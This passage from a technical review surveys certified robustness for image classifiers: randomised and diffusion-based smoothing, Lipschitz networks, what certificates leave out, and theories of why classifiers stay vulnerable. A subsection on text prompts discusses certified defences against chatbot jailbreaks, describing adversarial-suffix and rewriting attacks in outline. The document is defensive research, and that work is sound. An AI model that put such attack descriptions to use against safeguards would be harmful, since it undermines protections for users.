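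Zhang and colleagues also removed the denoiser and fine-tuned BEiT-large on noisy pictures, much as Cohen and colleagues had trained their networks in 2019. The fine-tuned model certified 70.2% at radius 0.5, only about one point less than with the diffusion model. At radius 3 it did better without the denoiser, certifying 17.0% compared with 13.1%. The denoiser's main advantage is that it works without retraining the classifier.

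BEiT-large is larger than ResNet-50, has a different architecture and was trained on far more images, and these experiments don't separate the effects of those differences. But a large pretrained classifier isn't always necessary. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had been trained only on that dataset, using denoised images, and reached 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A large pretrained transformer without this fine-tuning reached 63.0%.

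The ImageNet results are evidence against Hendrycks's 2022 view that general advances in AI barely improve robustness, at least for small ℓ2 changes. Smoothing converts accuracy on noisy images into a guarantee, so any model that classifies noisy images more accurately gets larger certificates.

### From DiffSmooth to 2026

DiffSmooth, Zhang and colleagues' own method, denoises each noisy copy of a picture, then makes 21 versions of it with a smaller amount of added noise. A classifier trained on noisy pictures runs on all 21, and its averaged output decides that copy's vote. The certificate stays valid because this whole procedure counts as the base classifier. With BEiT-large, certified accuracy was 77.2% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at radius 1 and 24.8% at radius 3.

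Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough split of the improvement between the network and the method. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures reaches 48.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 28.6 points less than DiffSmooth with BEiT-large. Switching to BEiT-large accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of that difference, depending on whether the network or the method is changed first. At radius 3 the switch accounts for less than half, so the method matters more there.

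Several teams have since adapted the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned only about 1% of a classifier's parameters on denoised pictures, leaving out those it no longer recognised as the original class. Their classifier is less than a third the size of BEiT-large, yet it certified 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2. DiffSmooth does better at four of the five radii they report, but they leave it out of their comparison and present their own results as the best at every radius.

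Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues instead searched for noise that makes the denoiser's errors as harmful as possible, and trained the classifier on the results (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). They report certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 56% at 1.5 and 29% at 3. They tested on only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points.

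The table compares the best results before diffusion denoised smoothing with those after it. The last column includes only tests on at least 500 images.

| ℓ2 radius | Best older method | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 77.2% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 1 | 45.0% | 54.3% | 63.2% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 53.0% (Zhang and colleagues) |
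| 2 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 39.4% (Jang and colleagues) |
| 3 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 24.8% (Zhang and colleagues) |

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2023, and none of the later methods described here has beaten 77.2%. At radius 3 it has barely moved since 2021, except for Hedayatnia and colleagues' 29%, which has yet to be confirmed on a larger sample. Limited budgets may partly explain the lack of progress at 0.5, since the teams of 2024 and 2025 used smaller classifiers than BEiT-large. Their fine-tuning methods could probably beat 77.2% if applied to a stronger image model.

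Jeong and Shin tried to get good results at both small and large radii from a single system. It starts at the highest noise level, accepts the answer if the vote is confident enough, and otherwise moves to a lower level. With noise levels up to σ = 1 and a fine-tuned denoiser, the system certified 44.0% at radius 0.5 and 14.1% at radius 2, compared with 25.8% and 12.6% for the ordinary method at σ = 1. Its accuracy without an attack was 72.5%, up from 30.6%.

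Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the researchers also certify the choice and use the smaller of the two certified radii. They report relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) provides certificates for diffusion classifiers, which pick the class that gives the best reconstruction of the image. The leaderboard excludes these classifiers. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they reached 38.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 30.7% for diffusion denoised smoothing without extra training data. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table above, because the same radius allows a change per colour value 3.5 times as large in a 64-pixel picture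 as in a 224-pixel one.

### The cost of a certificate

Each certificate takes thousands of model runs. Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds on one graphics processor to denoise 10,000 copies of a single ImageNet image, and another 11 seconds to classify them with ResNet-50. At that rate, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take almost eleven months. Most of these studies therefore certify between 100 and 1,000 images.

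Diffusion classifiers can cost far more. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 copies, 100 timesteps and 10 classes multiply to ten million model runs per picture.

Some methods have become faster. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to recognise noisy pictures directly, using the noise schedule of diffusion models. On their hardware, it certified a picture in six seconds using 10,000 noisy copies, compared with almost four minutes for diffusion denoised smoothing and 52 minutes for DensePure, which repeats a multi-step denoising process and takes a vote. A deeper version reached 64.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, slightly below DensePure's 64.6%, and did much better than DensePure at larger radii.

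Methods without a denoiser also need a lot of computation when they use more noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each, and proposes a model that estimates the radius instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates how noise passes through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

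The guarantee is also probabilistic. At the usual 99.9% confidence, random sampling of the noise has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large for any given image. Across 50,000 images, that allows up to 50 such errors on average. This chance of error comes entirely from the sampling, so a stronger attack can't increase it. Sun and colleagues' method needs two certificates to hold at once, so each is allowed only half the total chance of error.

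The proof also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. In practice, a system takes a limited number of votes and may abstain if the result is too close. Carlini and colleagues mention ten copies as an example for ordinary predictions. Using so few takes far less computation than certification but makes chance more likely to affect the result.

### Why the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures don't compare

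The best certified accuracy on ImageNet, 77.2%, is higher than the leaderboard's best accuracy under attack, 62.12%. This doesn't mean that proofs have overtaken attacks, because the two figures use very different limits. On the leaderboard the attacker may change every colour value by 4/255. In a 224 by 224 picture, that change has an ℓ2 length of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

which is about twelve times the radius of 0.5. Raising every value by a single step already has a length of 1.5. A certificate at radius 0.5 therefore doesn't cover even the smallest possible change to the whole picture. On CIFAR-10 the mismatch is milder, because the pictures have fewer values. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 there has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

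Some changes within the ℓ2 limit exceed the ℓ∞ limit, such as altering a single colour value by 127 steps when the leaderboard allows only four.

Certifying robustness up to the leaderboard's limit with Gaussian smoothing would require a radius of 6.1. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture received the same label, the noise level σ would have to be at least 1.9, almost twice the highest level in common use. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues' classifier already labels only 60.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

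## Proofs from network design, and what certificates leave out

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs thousands of model runs to certify one picture. The alternative is a network built so that its sensitivity to small changes has a known limit. A single run then gives both the label and the certificate, and the guarantee involves no sampling.

### From a score gap to a certificate

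A classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of the scores is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of pictures x and x′. F(x) is the list of scores, and both lengths are Euclidean. If L is 1, moving the picture by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1.

An attacker wants the second-highest score to overtake the highest. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, each of the two can change by d/√2, which closes the gap between them by √2 · d. So no change shorter than

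gap / (√2 · L)

can alter the label.

With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or about 36/255, the smallest radius that studies of Lipschitz networks usually report. A radius of 1 needs a gap of about 1.41. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by one step each. Within a radius of 1, the attacker can change 65,025 values by one step each.

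A large gap doesn't help if L is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plotted how the gap changes around a CIFAR-10 picture. For an ordinary ResNet-56, the gap was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Limiting L isn't enough either, because a network can have L = 1 and still produce tiny gaps between class scores. Researchers therefore often subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that its original score has to exceed the others by a margin.

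### Why Lipschitz networks stayed small

Networks made of standard layers, except attention layers, have a finite Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The product of the individual layers' constants is an upper bound that is easier to compute. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer stretches any input.

The product is usually far too high, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of its input and halves the vertical part, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Ten such pairs have a product of about a million, which would shrink every certificate a millionfold.

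Orthogonal layers avoid most of this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. But an ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. Earlier methods restored it by recomputing an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, often using matrix inverses or long series. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that several of these methods did not easily fit in memory with ImageNet-sized images.

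Making the networks deeper often didn't help. In the same team's CIFAR-10 tests, going from 6 to 12 blocks lowered a plain convolutional network's certified accuracy from 64.0% to 59.2%, and with 18 blocks training failed to converge. Ordinary image networks solve this problem with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The easily computed bound on such a block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the branch's constant. This is tight only if the input and the branch's output point the same way, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. If they are at right angles and the branch preserves length, the block stretches its input by a factor of √2, but the bound is 2.

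Transformers, the architecture behind many of the best undefended classifiers, were not an option, because standard attention multiplies parts of the input by each other and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From LiResNet to LipNeXt

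Hu, Zou and colleagues designed LiResNet to address the loose residual bound. Its residual branch is a single convolution with no nonlinear step, so the whole block is linear and its Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate. The nonlinear step comes after the block. LiResNet kept improving on CIFAR-10 as depth increased to 18 blocks, and it produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

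BRONet, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds orthogonal layers from the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix is a reflection for any V with independent columns, so it needs no iterative approximation. A new loss stops rewarding the network for widening gaps that are already large, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for other images. Certified accuracy rose from 35.3% for the LiResNet baseline to 37.6%, and the loss alone accounted for 1.3 of the 2.3 points.

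In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed much of the computation that orthogonality had required. Their optimiser never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices, which mathematicians call the orthogonal manifold. Instead of adding a correction to a matrix X, it computes

X_new = X · exp(A)

where A is skew-symmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign). The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is its product with X. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are nearly exact. Once per pass through the data, the optimiser resets X to the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

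LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it shifts the picture, possibly also flipping the sign of every value. So LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best, with a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.6% for no shifts and 67.4% for shifting all channels.

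Their ImageNet results are below. They trained a separate network for each radius, so each certified figure has its own clean accuracy. Training time is in minutes per pass through the data, scaled to one machine with eight H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Training time | Synthetic pictures | Clean, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 1 | Clean, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
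| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | No | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ (2024) | 83 million | – | Yes | – | – | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | No | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | Yes | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | No | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | No | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

(The 2023 paper gives LiResNet 86 million parameters on ImageNet, not 51 million.)

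Hu, Hu and Fredrikson describe these results as gains of 8 points at ε = 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain is over a single older network about a fortieth of LipNeXt's size. At 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without synthetic pictures, but only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with them. LipNeXt would probably benefit from synthetic pictures too, as it did on CIFAR-10. Its training time is more impressive, since the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains slightly faster than a BRONet less than a tenth of its size.

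To test scaling, they trained networks of different shapes on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The accuracies below are in the same order as the sizes, and the certificates are for ε = 1.

| Held fixed | Sizes tested | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | Width 1,024; 1,456; 2,048; 2,896; 4,096 | 40.5; 43.5; 45.8; 48.5; 51.7 | 22.9; 24.5; 26.2; 28.2; 30.0 |
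| Width 2,048 | 8; 16; 32; 64; 128 layers | 30.7; 43.5; 45.8; 47.0; 47.5 | 22.4; 24.7; 26.2; 26.9; 26.8 |
| 1 billion parameters | 8; 16; 32; 64; 128 layers | 49.5; 50.4; 51.7; 51.2; 50.1 | 28.6; 29.2; 30.0; 29.6; 28.9 |

Each step in width roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign that the gains are shrinking. Depth seems to stop helping after 64 layers, but that result is doubtful because the network with 128 layers and width 2,048 appears in two rows, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. If the higher figure is right, depth was still helping.

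### Lipschitz networks and smoothing at ε = 1

Smoothing is far more accurate at this radius. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 54.3% for diffusion denoised smoothing in 2022 and 63.2% for DiffSmooth in 2023. Both smoothing results rely on a classifier pretrained on extra pictures, but that isn't the main reason for the difference, because Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% at this radius in 2019 without extra data. Later methods reached 45% before diffusion models came into use.

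Scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap between LipNeXt and DiffSmooth. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points on the full set of classes. Even at the faster rate of the 400-class experiment, it would need more than twenty further doublings to match DiffSmooth.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is a Lipschitz method. If p is the share of noisy copies that get a given label, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. Averaging over noise limits the smoothed classifier's sensitivity without restricting the underlying network. A Lipschitz network must respect the limit in every layer, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy.

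In return, certification takes very little compute. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, whereas diffusion denoised smoothing would need months on a single processor. The certificate also has no sampling error, so it avoids the usual 0.1% chance of being false.

But this holds only if the software is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, the training method that LiResNet builds on. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified radius. A common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues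 warn that this makes the validity of its constant depend on rounding throughout the pipeline.

### Whether certified progress has stalled

Certified accuracy is still rising for Lipschitz networks at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the best result with synthetic images went from 70.1% in 2023 to 78.3% in 2025 and 81.7% in 2026. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by 6.2 points in three years, which is slow given that the best undefended classifier is still about 50 points ahead. At ε = 1, the rise from 14.2% to 22.4% is large in relative terms, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

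Progress in smoothing on ImageNet appears to have stalled, since the best results at most radii date from 2023. Newer papers don't always compare their results with the best earlier ones. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and claims to beat every baseline it lists, but DiffSmooth had already reached 53.0% in 2023. Differences in training data may explain some of the gap.

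Bound propagation is another way to get deterministic certificates. It works through the network layer by layer, calculating lower and upper limits on each neuron's value under any permitted change. An image is certified if the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score. The ranges between these limits tend to widen with each layer. Both bound propagation and exact verifiers, which always find either a proof or a counterexample, take too much time and memory for large networks. A yearly competition compares verifiers under equal conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

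### What a certificate leaves out

Certified radii are small. On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 does not cover changing every colour value by one step. An attacker can also rotate or shift the picture slightly, which looks harmless but causes a large ℓ2 change, so an ℓ2 certificate rarely covers it.

A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image a frog has an unlimited certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images, but checking this requires the correct labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

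Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Position* to argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by much more than the certified radius, and the classifier confidently labels it a speed limit sign. The altered picture can also have a certificate, which guarantees that small changes won't correct the mistake. So a certificate doesn't show whether a picture has already been attacked.

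They also argue that certificates can help attackers. A certificate marks out a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who can see it knows where not to search. They therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, which would make certification a form of security theatre.

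Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that incomplete protection is still an improvement. They accept this but expect that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be trusted to understand its limits. They answer that other people will also rely on these systems and may overestimate what the certificates cover.

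The first reply is stronger than they acknowledge. If the attacker can't change a picture by more than ε, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε, then the original picture lies inside the certified region and the attack can't have changed its label. The stop sign example works only because the attacker exceeded the limit. The disagreement therefore depends on whether real attackers stay within a small ℓp distance, and the 2021 list gave good reasons to think that many don't.

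### Certificates for text prompts

Even defining a small change is hard for text. Slightly altering a picture's colours normally leaves its subject the same, so a ball around the picture is a reasonable set of inputs to give the same label. Text has no equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word. A ball defined by the number of changed words therefore includes requests that deserve different answers and leaves out most rewordings of the same request.

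Researchers have certified text systems by counting edits. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 text classifier with a Lipschitz constant defined for edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts. A single run of the classifier certifies how many edits can be made to a text without changing its label.

SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. Voting helps a lot if the random changes usually break the attack. For example, if each of 11 copies independently has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, a majority of the 11 copies will be safe about 98.8% of the time.

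Unlike an image certificate, however, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the attack behaves. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers prompts made up of a request followed by an adversarial suffix, and assumes that the suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice. In its tests of a gradient-based attack and one that rewrites the request in ordinary language, success declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with a certain probability after k changes. This is more realistic, but it is still based on known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

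*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its guarantee on the number of changed tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The system keeps the fixed parts of the prompt, randomly removes tokens from the rest, and combines the model's answers to many such copies. On Llama-3, an open-weight model, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% utility on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that change characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, so it isn't a certified rate.

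A simplified version of this method shows why the certified radius is small. Suppose each copy keeps 20 tokens of a 100-token request, and an attacker has changed three tokens. About 51% of the copies then contain none of the changed tokens, so if every copy originally led to a refusal, a majority still would. With four changed tokens, only about 40% of copies are unaffected, so the guarantee fails. Keeping five tokens per copy would extend the guarantee to 12 changed tokens, but a model can rarely understand a request from five of its tokens. Cheng and colleagues ease this trade-off by training the model to handle missing text. An attacker who rewrites the whole request still changes far more tokens than such a guarantee covers.

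## Comparisons with human vision and theories of why classifiers stay vulnerable

If some permitted changes alter what a picture shows, even a classifier that matched human vision exactly would score below 100%. How much classifiers can still improve therefore depends partly on how people label attacked images.

### Human labels for attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers labelled each attacked image, marked their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

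The three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Assuming people would also correctly label the 7,371 images that the classifier got right, human accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46%. The team's fitted scaling curves level off near the same value.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the classifier, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

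By this count, about 7% of the test set became invalid, somewhat less than the headline figure of 10%. The 10% is the average human error rate, which includes errors that the attack didn't cause. The reported accuracies imply that people also mislabelled roughly 11 to 15% of the same images before the attack, which accounts for three or four of the 10 percentage points.

The estimate also relies on only three colleagues, who never labelled the 7,371 images on which it assumes perfect accuracy. A human error rate of 3% on those images would lower the total by about two points. Because the attack targeted a network, the 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness in the sense used for classifiers. If an attacker could optimize images against a person's vision in the same way, the person might make many more errors.

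Still, the robustness record is closer to the human estimate, which is about 15 points higher, than to the best undefended classifier's clean accuracy, which is 24 points higher. Removing the invalid images raises the 2024 classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so people stay about 17 points ahead.

Two smaller observations also suggest that a change of 8/255 isn't as subtle as researchers often assume. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers noticed over 80% of the time that an image had been altered at this limit. Noticing a change is different from being misled by it, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an audience that misread two attacked images the same way the model did. That was an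 informal demonstration in which the audience chose from a short list of classes, so it adds only a little to the labelling study.

### Useful but fragile features

Invalid images explain some of the missing accuracy, but classifiers also fail on many images that people find easy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation, which is that a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see and that small changes can reverse.

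In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if

average of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each picture:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature passes the first test and fails the second.

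The main evidence comes from a training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They attacked each training picture until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match, so a person might see a frog labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the attacks must have added patterns that also predict those labels in ordinary pictures.

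This theory predicts that an attack on one network will often work on another, since both learn from the same patterns. It also predicts that robust training will reduce clean accuracy, because the classifier has to give up useful information. Researchers have since found useful but fragile features in other kinds of data, as in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). But *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which fragile features mislead standard classifiers and robust classifiers do better.

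Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the theory covers only some attacks. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If it didn't, they called it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a weakness specific to the original network.

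When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the attacked CIFAR-10 images, ordinary attacks kept their intended wrong label 95% of the time. Attacks built not to transfer to other copies kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% of those images went back to the correct label. Bugs were common among the smallest attacks on standard networks, while larger attacks mostly used fragile features. Adversarial training protected against bugs and raised the size of change needed to manipulate features to around 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

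### The accuracy trade-off and the need for data

If fragile features carry information that no other features do, a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018).

In a numerical example, each input has one strong clue, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Averaging the weak clues reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so a classifier that uses them is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can reverse the weak clues' averages, which makes that classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time with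 or without the attack.

No classifier can have both 99.9% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy in this setting. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) points out that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy would remain even with infinite data and the best possible classifiers.

Another theory is that classifiers stay vulnerable because they are trained on too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. In their simplest case, where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, it needs more by a factor of at least order √d, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour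 values, √d is about 55, but this isn't a reliable estimate for photographs because the gap depends on how the data is distributed (*It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey).

The data theory predicts that robust classifiers will do much better on training images than on new ones, and that extra training images will help. Top leaderboard classifiers do overfit, and synthetic images have helped a lot, as the theory predicts. The trade-off theory fits the evidence less well, because record holders have improved in both clean and robust accuracy. A trade-off could still exist at the best achievable accuracy, but classifiers in 2021 evidently hadn't reached it.

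### Features in shared directions

Unlike the theories so far, which concern the data, superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap and few are active at once.

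The overlap gives an attacker an opening. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, and each direction has length 1, the network reads feature j as

a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i · (v_i · v_j)

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the reading, but activating all 100 by 0.1 each adds 0.5. Interference rarely lines up this way in ordinary pictures, though an attacker can arrange it deliberately.

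Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small artificial networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, they could test only the second effect, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition there indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct each layer's activity from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better for robust networks, which suggests that their features overlap less.

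Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In artificial networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone, and its cosine similarity to the attacks PGD found was at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced similar overlaps, and 5% when it didn't. When the networks had enough dimensions for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

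The result was weaker on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong regularisation, which makes a wide network use fewer dimensions, raised it to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, which seems right.

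*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with fragile features. A small network received 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. With fewer features to store, it needed less overlap between them. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment made this outcome very likely, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones and the attack was several times larger than any value a weak feature could take.

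### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the set of all images that a network confidently puts in a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold:

PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x. Most images with a high p(c | x) look nothing like the class. To sample them, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until p(c | x) exceeds 90%.

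They measure the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound on the dimension when the dimension is high.

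For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural images have about 10 dimensions by the same measure. The nearest-neighbour measure gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The paper's opening figure mixes the two measures, comparing the network's 3,060 with the 20 for natural images. The difference is large by either measure, and it is larger still on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000.

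Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every point in image space, so any picture of a dog has an image nearby that the classifier labels a cat. The theory gets its name from the fact that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, raising the dimension from low to full cuts the expected squared distance from a random image from about 500 to about 50. The distance falls as the theory predicts, but a squared distance of 50 means a length of about 7, four times the largest change allowed at 8/255, so the simplified model doesn't explain by itself why such small attacks succeed.

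The theory predicts that more robust networks will have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of natural images. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, samples started to look like horses, dogs or deer.

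This correlation does not prove causation, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Robust networks are also less confident, typically 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects more extreme images for them than for a standard network.

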